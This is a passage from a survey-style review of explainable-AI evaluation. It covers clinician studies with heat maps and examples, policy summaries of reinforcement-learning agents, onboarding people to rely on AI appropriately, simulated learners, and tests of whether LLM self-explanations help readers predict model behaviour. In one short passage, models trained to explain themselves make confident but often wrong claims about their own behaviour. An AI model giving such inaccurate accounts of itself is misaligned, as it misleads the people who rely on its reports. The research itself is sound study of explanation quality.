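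In skin cancer diagnosis, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller average gain. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations added. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

### Does the explanation add anything to the AI's answer?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. They searched for studies up to November 2025. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias. They automatically gave this rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, so the pneumothorax experiment would have received it too.

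Of 34 studies that measured clinicians' diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, but not all of these results separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice. The count includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that found little sign that explanations helped beyond the AI's prediction. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help, then with the prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that participants changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse.

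Ud Din and colleagues found the same weakness in other studies that they rated as more reliable. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with the AI's output alone. Forty-five emergency physicians whose hospital gave them an AI system with heat maps for COVID-19 X-rays in their normal work did not change their diagnoses. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, which compared AI predictions with and without saliency maps for diagnosing genetic syndromes, also reports limited impact on diagnostic performance. Clinicians found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, so agreement seems to have strongly influenced their opinion of it, as with the certifications.

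### Examples for clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues are more positive about explanations that use examples, which 11 of the studies tested. They suggest that clinicians think more actively when they compare cases than when they look at a region highlighted by a heat map. In one study, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians who saw arguments for and against a diagnosis were better at judging when to trust the AI than those who saw the usual single prediction.

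This is limited support for Bayesian teaching. The largest study had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. It also tested a different kind of example, images altered to change the AI's answer, against two kinds of heat map. Participants rated the altered images higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these ratings don't measure diagnostic accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues caution that differences in study design make it hard to compare types of explanation.

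Examples can also serve different purposes, and a good set for one could be a poor set for another. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan may want to see earlier patients with similar images and confirmed diagnoses, to help diagnose the current patient. *Mind the gap*, a paper on systems that retrieve such cases, treats a reliable diagnosis as essential, because even a very similar image can mislead without one. The teaching sets in the pneumothorax study were meant to help the doctor predict the AI, so each included two of the AI's mistakes.

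None of the 33 explanation methods that Ud Din and colleagues list chooses explanations by simulating what a clinician would conclude from them. Some have a learner model, but only in the broad sense that Yang, Folke and Shafto use. We can therefore learn from the larger studies whether clinicians benefit from heat maps or examples, but not whether a learner model helps to choose better explanations.

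### Trust is not the same as good judgement

Many clinical studies ask doctors how much they trust an AI after seeing its explanations. Four of the seven medical-imaging studies reviewed in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with higher trust. But higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and doctors need to trust the AI less on the cases it gets wrong.

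Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly measured whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the cases included deliberate misclassifications. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about several types of explanation. Most said it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses.

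Doctors may accept a wrong answer because the explanation looks medically sensible. Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, distinguish between a plausible explanation, which matches what a clinician expects, and a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. Clinicians can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but they have to check faithfulness against the model.

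Durak and colleagues note that some pneumothorax detectors have learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Such a model can score well on X-rays of patients who have already been treated and fail on those of untreated patients, whom it would be most useful to identify. In the pneumothorax study, one reason participants could select for certifying the AI was that it had "looked in the right place", which is a judgement of plausibility. The heat map was faithful to the last step, in which the target model turned pixel probabilities into a diagnosis, but it didn't show which features of the X-ray had led AlbuNet to those probabilities.

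The format of an explanation also affects reliance when the explanation is text. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI advice or with one of three forms of advice from a language model. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary of the results, physicians did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

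## Can the same method explain an agent that acts over time?

An image classifier gives one answer for each image. Other AI systems, called agents, take a series of actions, each of which affects the situation they face next. For example, a self-driving car may change lane and end up behind a lorry. The situation at a given moment is a state, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and a sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

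To explain an agent by example, researchers show people some states and the action the agent took in each, or short trajectories. They call the chosen set a policy summary. The target inference is the agent's whole policy or the goal behind it, so a person who has learned it should be able to predict the agent's actions in states the summary left out.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, express the choice of a summary as a search for the set T of k state–action pairs that maximises

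ρ( π̂(T, M), π* )

Here π* is the agent's actual policy, M is the learner model, π̂(T, M) is the policy that M would infer for the agent from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. M has the same role as in Bayesian teaching, but this search always picks the best set.

### Two ways to learn by watching

Someone who watches an agent can generalise in at least two ways. In imitation learning, the person assumes the agent will do in a new state what it did in similar states, without any idea of its purpose. The PLDA learner for photographs worked the same way. Lage and colleagues link this approach to the psychological theory that people classify new objects by comparing them with ones they remember.

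Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can over time. Inverse reinforcement learning works out those rewards, and so the agent's goal, from its behaviour. For example, if a robot taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. A person who has worked this out can predict the taxi's route on a map they have never seen.

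There is evidence that people sometimes interpret each other's actions this way. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which dates from a 2016 conference, combines inverse reinforcement learning with Bayesian models of teaching. It treats a teacher's demonstrations as signals of the rewards an observer should infer.

### One row of squares, two learners

A very small grid world shows why the choice of learner matters. The world is a row of seven squares, numbered 1 to 7. At each step, a robot can move one square left or right, or stay where it is. It always heads for square 4 and then stays there.

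The imitation learner predicts that the robot will do whatever it did in the nearest square the learner has seen. The inverse reinforcement learner assumes that the robot takes the shortest route to a goal square, and at first considers all seven squares equally likely to be the goal.

| Examples shown | Imitation learner: correct predictions for the other squares | Inverse reinforcement learner: belief that the goal is square 4 |
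|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| Right from 1, left from 7 | 4 of 5 | 1/5 |
| Right from 3, left from 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 |

The inverse reinforcement learner needs only the example of the robot staying at square 4, because the robot would stay put only at its goal. From the same example, the imitation learner concludes that the robot never moves. The imitation learner does better with the two moves from the ends of the row, copying each move across its half and going wrong only in the middle. From those two moves, the inverse reinforcement learner can infer only that the goal is not at either end.

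The moves from squares 3 and 5 work for both learners. However, a designer who considered only the imitation learner would have no reason to prefer them to the moves from the ends, and one who considered only the inverse reinforcement learner would stop after one example.

### Matching the summary to the learner

Lage and colleagues built summaries for both kinds of learner. Their imitation learner links every state to the others by similarity. It scores an action in an unseen state by averaging that action's scores in the other states, weighted by similarity, so the actions shown in the summary carry over to similar states. The researchers knew the agent's real policy, so they could build the summary one state at a time, always adding the state that left the learner model with the fewest wrong predictions.

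Their inverse reinforcement learner describes each state by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the agent chooses action a over action a′ in state s, then

w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′) ) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights and μ is the total of each feature that the agent can expect to meet after taking the action, with later amounts counting for less. The comparison between mud and extra steps is an inequality of this kind. An existing algorithm adds trajectories until their inequalities narrow down the weights as far as the full policy would. If there was still room in the summary, the researchers filled it with random trajectories.

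They first tested the summaries on the learner models themselves, in three settings: a 9 × 9 grid whose coloured tiles carried different rewards, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent reads six biomarkers and decides whether to give each of two drugs. With a few exceptions, each learner model predicted the agent's actions much better from a summary built for it than from one built for the other model.

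The researchers then recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary, either for the coloured grid or for the HIV simulator with the medical names disguised, and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of the two learner models on the same nine states. Random guessing would score 25% for HIV and 20% for the grid.

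| Setting | Summary built for | Imitation model | Inverse reinforcement model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Inverse reinforcement | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Inverse reinforcement | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV setting, people predicted significantly better from the summary built for an imitation learner. When the researchers asked how they had decided, about 78% described imitation, with answers such as "I tried to match the blood test to the examples", and only one person described inferring the agent's goal.

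This is good evidence that a summary built for the wrong learner can do worse than one built for the right learner, but weaker evidence that the learner model produced good examples, because no group saw a random summary. The imitation summary also showed twelve separate states, while the other showed four runs of three consecutive states. The runs probably gave people less variety to compare.

In the grid, the choice of summary made no difference, even though the researchers had picked summaries and test states on which the learner models differed sharply. About 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal scored 66%, compared with 27% for those who imitated. The summary built for inverse reinforcement learning gave no advantage even to the group that inferred a goal, which had only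 about 20 people, although the corresponding learner model had scored 100% with one summary and 22% with the other.

One reason may be that people reasoned about features that the model lacked. Some thought the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only tile colour mattered. In the HIV setting, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts. Lage and colleagues suggest that because people used different features and had limited capacity, they did worse than a learner model with a matching summary but, in the grid, better than a learner model with the wrong summary.

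### Exact and approximate learners

Even if people infer goals, they may not do it precisely. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested ways to teach people the driving style of a simulated car, which depended on how it traded off safety against efficiency. Its exact Bayesian learner rules out every trade-off for which the car's trajectory is not perfectly optimal, so a single example was enough to teach it. The study compared this with five approximate learners, which tolerate small differences or make a trade-off less probable instead of ruling it out. In a test, 161 people had to pick out the car's trajectory in new traffic scenes. Examples chosen for most of the approximate learners helped them little more than examples chosen for the exact one. The best approximate learner did significantly better than the exact one (p = 0.025). It keeps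 any trade-off whose ideal trajectory would lie close to the one shown, as if people can't tell similar paths apart. But it did not significantly beat examples from random scenes (p = 0.23) until the examples were made to cover every driving strategy, such as merging in front of another car and merging behind it (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple comparisons). People who had seen only one of two opposite strategies tended to assume that the car always used it, and did worse than people who had seen neither.

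The classifier studies each used only one learner model, so their results don't show whether a different one would have led to better examples.

### Summaries without a learner

Other researchers skip the learner model and select states by a rule about the agent alone. The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. They score the importance of a state s by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

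where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in that state, and the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. A state is important if the worst action would cost the agent much more than the best one. The algorithm runs the agent through many simulated games, keeps the most important moments and shows each as a short clip with the moves before and after it.

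Suppose the robot in the row of seven squares loses one point for every time step it spends away from square 4. It then loses two more points with the worst move than with the best move at squares 2, 3, 5 and 6, but only one more at squares 1, 4 and 7. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore skip the example at square 4, which would have been enough for the inverse reinforcement learner. It could also pick the moves from squares 2 and 3, which both go right, and lead an imitation learner to expect the robot to move right everywhere. Amir and Amir recognised this risk of repetition and designed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

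They tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. Participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. They were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, partly because the strongest agent took more risks early on and so looked worse than it was. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of telling the two weakest agents apart were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS.

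These effects are larger than any the Rutgers group found for examples, but participants only had to judge which agent was better, and a clip of a ghost eating Pac-Man is fairly direct evidence of that. They did not have to predict the agents' moves, which Amir and Amir list as a possible test for later work. The method also depends on the agent's estimates of future reward, so it may select the wrong moments as important if the agent is badly trained.

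### User studies since 2025

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with written summaries that GPT-4 Turbo produced from descriptions of 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. But this preference was a poor guide to how much they learned, because the two formats did not differ significantly on any of the three questions in which participants had to match a summary to the right agent among three videos.

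Two smaller projects also used no learner model. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes summaries of how several agents coordinate. Twenty participants answered questions about the agents better with these summaries than with a simpler baseline, but rated the summaries higher only for completeness. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people saw an explanation of an agent's decisions and picked the goal they thought it was pursuing. With one method, Dataset Similarity Explanation, they were right 53% of the time and had the most trouble with goals that called for similar strategies.

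*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a master's-level experiment, is the most direct follow-up to Lage and colleagues. Thirty-nine people learned how two robots, one of them a taxi that avoided mud, behaved on small grids. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, which earlier researchers had chosen with an inverse reinforcement learner. That model tracks many guesses about the reward weights and lowers the probability of those that conflict with a demonstration.

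Narayan varied the practice tests between demonstrations. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its prediction in writing, and a third corrected a wrong route and explained the error. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes in an earlier study, such as treating a mud square as a smaller penalty than two steps. The groups' predictions did not differ significantly, either immediately afterwards or a day or so later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between those two tests while the other got slightly worse, which Narayan presents as a sign of better retention, but this difference was not significant either.

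The written explanations are more informative about the learner model. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The 15 also predicted the robots' behavior better than most of the others. Narayan concludes that inverse reinforcement learning is a sound model of how people learn a robot's policy. That is plausible for grids with visible costs, where Lage and colleagues also found more goal inference than imitation. But all the demonstrations were chosen for people who learn that way, so the experiment can't show whether a summary built for imitation would have taught people less. More attentive participants may also have written better explanations and made better predictions.

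Letting people choose some of the examples may reduce the need to guess how they learn. According to *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), Qian and Unhelkar found in 2022 that people did best with a mix of demonstrations selected by the AI and demonstrations they requested. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) continues the work on learner models by proposing a fully Bayesian way to choose the states and actions, but leaves tests with people to future work.

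## Do other methods that simulate the learner do better?

The imitation learner that Lage and colleagues used for policy summaries did not follow the Bayesian rule. Other researchers have also simulated learners that do not follow it. Some use the simulation to choose examples, as Bayesian teaching does. Others use it to score explanations from existing methods, so they can drop the unhelpful ones before running a user study.

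### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

Someone who works with an AI system has to decide, case by case, whether to use its answer or their own. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a way to choose examples that teach people to make this decision.

Their learner model starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever the person feels unsure. It then adds a lesson from each teaching example, either "use the AI here" or "answer this yourself". Each lesson has a radius, which is how far the person extends it to similar cases. When a new case falls within the radius of one or more examples, the person follows the lesson with the most support among them, with more similar examples counting for more. Otherwise, the person follows the habit. The researchers based this on psychological work suggesting that people decide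 by recalling similar experiences.

The selection algorithm is greedy. At each step, it adds the example and radius that would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI working together. Suppose a person always uses the AI, and the AI is wrong about three questions on flowers and two on chemistry, all of which the person could answer. A flower example with a small radius prevents three errors. A larger radius might also cover the chemistry questions and one geography question that only the AI gets right. This prevents five errors and adds one, for a net gain of four, so the algorithm chooses it. The designer can rule out the larger radius by requiring the lesson to be correct for every case within the radius. The algorithm then chooses the flower example first and a chemistry example second, which prevents all five errors.

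With that requirement, the greedy choice comes with a guarantee. If L is the expected loss, such as the number of errors, then

L(greedy set) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best set) + (1/e) × L(no teaching)

where e is about 2.718. For example, if a person would make 30 errors without teaching and 10 after the best possible set of the same size, the greedy set leaves at most about 17. The Rutgers image studies have no comparable guarantee, because they sampled candidate sets at random. But the guarantee holds only for a learner who behaves as the model assumes.

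Mozannar and colleagues used simulated learners to find out which assumptions matter most. In one setting, the simulated person was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often. Without teaching, this person's accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below that of someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Thirty teaching examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points. When the algorithm had no information about the person's starting habit, the gap was only slightly larger, at 6.9 points. When it had no information about where the person tended to make mistakes, the gap was 13.5 points, so most of the benefit disappeared.

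### Half of the participants learned the lesson

The user study had 150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers divided the questions into 11 topics and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so they knew exactly what people should learn.

One group worked through nine examples chosen by the algorithm. After each one, participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting questions that marked the edge of the region, and a list of typical words. They then wrote themselves a rule. A second group saw examples selected with LIME, and a third received no teaching. In the test, participants could answer each of 15 questions themselves or press a button to use the AI's answer. Only the third group could see the AI's answer before deciding.

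The table shows F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Examples from the algorithm | Examples from LIME | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
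| People who wrote the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | (not applicable) |

The first group did significantly better than the other two on the questions they answered themselves. But on the questions where they used the AI, its answers scored 50.7, only slightly above the 46.7 it scored on the whole test. The teaching helped people notice when they could do better alone, but did little to help them notice when the AI could do better.

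Participants who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, while others in the same group scored 53.5. This is consistent with the lessons improving decisions, but more careful participants may have both written better lessons and made better decisions. Even participants who wrote the right lessons often failed to follow them when they used the AI.

We can't tell from the study how much the choice of examples contributed. The LIME group didn't see the contrasting questions or the word lists, so it differed from the first group in presentation as well as selection. The researchers tested random examples only in simulation, not with a group of participants. They also selected examples without information about participants' habits or typical mistakes, and their simulations suggest that this removes much of the method's advantage.

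### Adding rules in plain language

Half of the participants had failed to work out the right lesson, so the next version of the method stated it for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) also replaced the guesses about people's habits with data. They recorded how 25 people performed a task with and without the AI, then used these records to find regions where people relied on the AI too much or too little.

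A language model then described each region in words, based on descriptions of cases inside and outside it. An algorithm looked for counterexamples, such as a case outside the region that fitted the description well, and the language model revised its text. One region consisted of images of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways at night but didn't say they were empty. After the algorithm found a busy city street as a counterexample, the revised description mentioned traffic.

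During onboarding, participants solved one case from each region and received feedback. They then read the rule, saw how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and could browse more cases from it.

In the main experiment, about 50 participants in each condition looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. Those who used the AI without onboarding were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than people alone (78.5%) or the AI alone (79.0%). Onboarding raised accuracy to 82.6%, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests).

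A simpler form of onboarding, which used regions from another algorithm and gave no rules in words, reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than no onboarding, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the full method's gain did not come from practice alone. But they did not test the two kinds of onboarding against each other. Calculated from the published figures, the difference between them is 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be chance.

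The method made no difference in a second experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without onboarding and 74.4% with it. GPT-3.5 alone scored 72.9%, compared with 52.8% for people working alone, so a person who mostly used its answers would already do well. Its answers also included explanations and sometimes statements of uncertainty, which may have given people much of the information that onboarding was meant to provide.

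### Scoring explanations with a student model

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) simulate the learner by training one machine learning model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. Some students receive only the teacher's answers, while others also receive explanations, such as the words in a film review that mattered most to the teacher's answer. They then measure how often each student matches the teacher on new reviews, and count an explanation as good if it raises this rate.

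Students never see explanations during the test, because an explanation can give away the answer without conveying anything about how the model works. For instance, a method could highlight the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. Any student who saw these highlights in the test could learn the code and score perfectly. In the experiments, students given a code of this kind did no better or did worse.

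This objection applies to the barn study, because participants could see the examples chosen for a photograph while they predicted its label. A correct answer therefore shows that the examples conveyed the label for that photograph, but not that the participant could predict the classifier's label for the next one without help.

With 2,000 training reviews and no explanations, one student matched the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews. It matched on 95.2% with highlights based on attention (the weights that a language model gives to different words as it processes a text), 92.6% with LIME's highlights, and 92.4% with random highlights. The explanations ranked in a broadly similar order across different students and training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

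The test with people did not reproduce this order. Thirty crowdworkers in three groups read 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and some words highlighted, then predicted its answers to 20 new reviews without highlights. The researchers chose the reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them, so participants couldn't succeed by relying on their own judgment of the reviews. People who had seen random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was significant, and with so few people only a very large one would have been. The study also had no group without highlights.

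Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a few dozen fixed examples may be too few for people to learn to predict a model, and that letting them choose their own test inputs might help. Their student models learned from hundreds or thousands of examples. The score therefore measures how much information an explanation gives a model trained on that many examples, and a person may be able to use only a small part of it.

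### Training a simulated user for each task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues propose a more flexible simulation, called SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). The researcher decides which question users will answer and what they will see, then trains a machine learning model on the same information and the correct answers. The model's accuracy on new cases shows how much useful information the explanation contains. Researchers can repeat this for many explanation methods and test only the promising ones with people.

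They compared the simulated users with real ones on three tasks. In the first, the user predicted a model's output. In the second, the user said whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third, the user said whether the training data contained a particular error, in which missing ages had been filled in with the average age.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
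|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Find the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Model's output only | 67% | 41% |

Large differences between simulated users also appeared among people. In the second task, for example, LIME was far better than SHAP for both simulated users and people. LIME's weights show fairly directly whether raising a feature pushes the output up, whereas a positive SHAP value means only that the feature's current value contributed to a higher output. In the third task, SHAP was better for both groups.

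The simulated user's accuracies did not match people's, and small differences between conditions did not always hold for people. In the second task, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues warn against treating simulated accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

The evidence is weaker for the first task. The human figures come from an earlier study by other researchers, and Pruthi and colleagues point out that the differences it found among explanations were not statistically significant. A simulated user that reaches 100% also suggests that LIME's explanation nearly gives away the answer, which Pruthi and colleagues designed their test to avoid.

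Some of the simulated results were never tested with people. For example, simulations of users suggested that SHAP would help people predict a model's output and that explanations could reveal a second kind of data error, but the human studies tested neither.

### A check with professional fraud analysts

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tested SimEvals on a real job, reviewing online purchases for fraud. In an earlier study, professional analysts had done this with the help of a model's fraud score. Some also saw one of three explanations, each listing the six features that had influenced the score most. The measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose, so lower is better.

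Neither the analysts nor the simulated users did clearly better with any explanation than with the score alone. The analysts lost 9.7% to 11.6% with explanations and 9.2% without. The simulated users lost 7.1% to 10.3% with explanations and 9.7% without. The differences in both groups were within the margin of error. This agreement is modest support for the simulation, since one trained on only 1,000 transactions could easily miss a real difference.

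Comparing individual decisions gives a better idea of whether the simulation resembled the analysts. Martin and colleagues measured how well the simulated users' output predicted which transactions an analyst would call fraudulent, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated users scored between 0.68 and 0.73 and the original fraud score between 0.70 and 0.73, so training a separate user model added no detectable information about what analysts would do.

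The researchers also simulated a setup that the analysts had not tried, in which the user saw only the score and the explanation, without the transaction's 112 features. For two of the three explanations, the simulated user did nearly as well as it did with the features. Analysts might therefore be able to work faster with less information, but the researchers did not test this in practice. They only interviewed analysts about which features they considered important.

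### Can explanations help people predict a language model?

Language models can explain their own answers, and researchers can test these explanations on people or on other language models. The usual test is called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too, so the explanation is misleading if the model answers otherwise.

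The same paper extends the test to tasks such as summarising news, where nobody could predict the exact wording of the output. An explanation can still help a reader narrow down what the output will contain.

Readers often predict the model's answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this protocol, which measures the explanation's value by how much the second prediction improves on the first. The first prediction matters because a reader may already have a good idea of how the model will answer.

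*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this approach with both language models and people as readers. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and explained their answers. Readers then predicted each model's answers to follow-up questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Two other language models, one weaker and one stronger, served as readers. In a separate study, people read GPT-4's explanations for 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups. As in the barn study, the instructions called the AI a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer instead of giving their own.

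Explanations improved predictions for both people and language models. On average, the weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model had less to gain, because it could often predict the answer without help. Step-by-step reasoning and short justifications written afterwards helped about equally.

These gains may overstate how much the language models learned from the explanations. The models could decline to guess, and the accuracy figures probably count this as a failure, since the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question before it saw the explanation, and random guessing would score about 50%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the models answering more often. The gains also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions, and the question types with the largest gains differed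 between the two models.

Hong and Roth found that people and language models both did better with explanations, so the simulated readers matched people in the direction of the effect. This is weaker agreement than making the same predictions on the same questions. In the fraud study, the simulation also led to the right overall conclusion but didn't predict individual decisions particularly well.

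The more recent *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had a less favourable result. Five language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted how two other models would respond to altered versions of a prompt, and ordinary explanations from those two models did not help any of the five. Each reader saw the full transcript, either with or without the explanation. The prompts were open-ended and had led to unusual behaviour or mistakes.

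The researchers also tested explanations from models trained to explain themselves. These helped weaker readers but made stronger ones perform worse. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and many of these were wrong. Weak readers apparently benefited from having some guidance, while strong readers did better relying on their own judgement of the transcript.

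The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. A short answer to a yes-or-no question contains little information, so almost any explanation adds some, whereas a full transcript already shows a lot about how the model behaves. In both studies, though, weaker readers benefited more, so whether an explanation looks useful can depend on the choice of reader. We don't know which of these readers is most like a person, and it probably depends on the person's expertise.

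### Comparison with Bayesian teaching

None of these studies compared its method directly with Bayesian teaching, and they measured different things. The table shows, for each method, whether the learner's assumptions can be inspected, how the method was tested with people, and whether its explanations did better than a simple alternative.

| Method | Assumptions open to inspection? | What tests with people found | Against a simple baseline |
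|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teaching of image classifiers | Yes, except for the neural network that supplies the image features | Scores predicted people's answers only when the classifier was right | Beat random examples by about 3 points with faces; no overall gain over no examples in the barn study |
| Examples with a radius (Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) | Yes | Half drew the intended lessons | Beat random examples in simulation only |
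| Rules in plain language (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) | Yes, with habits measured from 25 people | Improved decisions in one task out of two | Beat no onboarding in one task; no test against random examples |
| Student models (Pruthi and colleagues) | No | No significant differences among 30 people | Beat random highlights with simulated students only |
| SimEvals (Chen and colleagues; Martin and colleagues) | No | Large differences carried over; individual decisions matched only modestly | Beat no explanation in some tasks, but not in fraud detection |
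| Language models as readers (Hong and Roth) | No | People and models both gained from explanations | Beat no explanation |

In their 2022 paper on how people read saliency maps, Yang and colleagues criticise student models and SimEvals as black boxes. They argue that even if such a simulation matched people well, designers could not use it to work out how to improve explanations, and it might fail without warning in a new setting.

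When a prediction about learners is wrong, the reason is much easier to find with an explicit learner model than with a student model. For example, the 2022 study on when to rely on an AI assumes that people extend a lesson to a region of similar cases. Some participants wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. The researchers could see which assumption had failed, and the next version of the method told people where each region ended.

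Explicit assumptions still have to be tested, and the barn study tested its own more thoroughly than most of the alternatives did. It compared the learner model's scores with people's answers on both helpful and misleading sets. Among the other methods, only the fraud study compared a simulation's predictions with people's individual decisions. Most of the rest measured whether people did better with the explanation, which can happen even if the learner model is wrong.

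Random examples are the most important missing baseline. Among these alternatives, only the study of student models included a random control with people, and the random highlights had the highest average. Bayesian teaching has beaten random examples with people once, in the study of children's faces, though by a small margin.

The traffic-light study provides the most direct evidence for designers who want people to make better decisions with an AI, because its participants became more accurate at the task itself. Its learner model was also the only one that started from measurements of how people already used the AI.

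## How closely must the learner model match real people?

A learner model can rank candidate sets of examples correctly even when its probabilities are far off, so a model that chooses examples well may still predict people's answers poorly.

Learner models can differ from people in how they perceive the cases, what they believe beforehand, how precisely they calculate, and whether they take into account that someone chose the examples. The table shows what the classifier studies assumed on each point and whether they tested it.

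| Possible mismatch | What the learner models assumed | Did the studies test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People see the same features as the target model | Only indirectly, by comparing scores with people's answers in the ImageNet study |
| Starting beliefs | ImageNet: both labels equally likely. Adversarial photographs: a lean towards the target model's label. X-rays: no starting belief | The ImageNet study measured people's starting beliefs but did not build them into the learner model |
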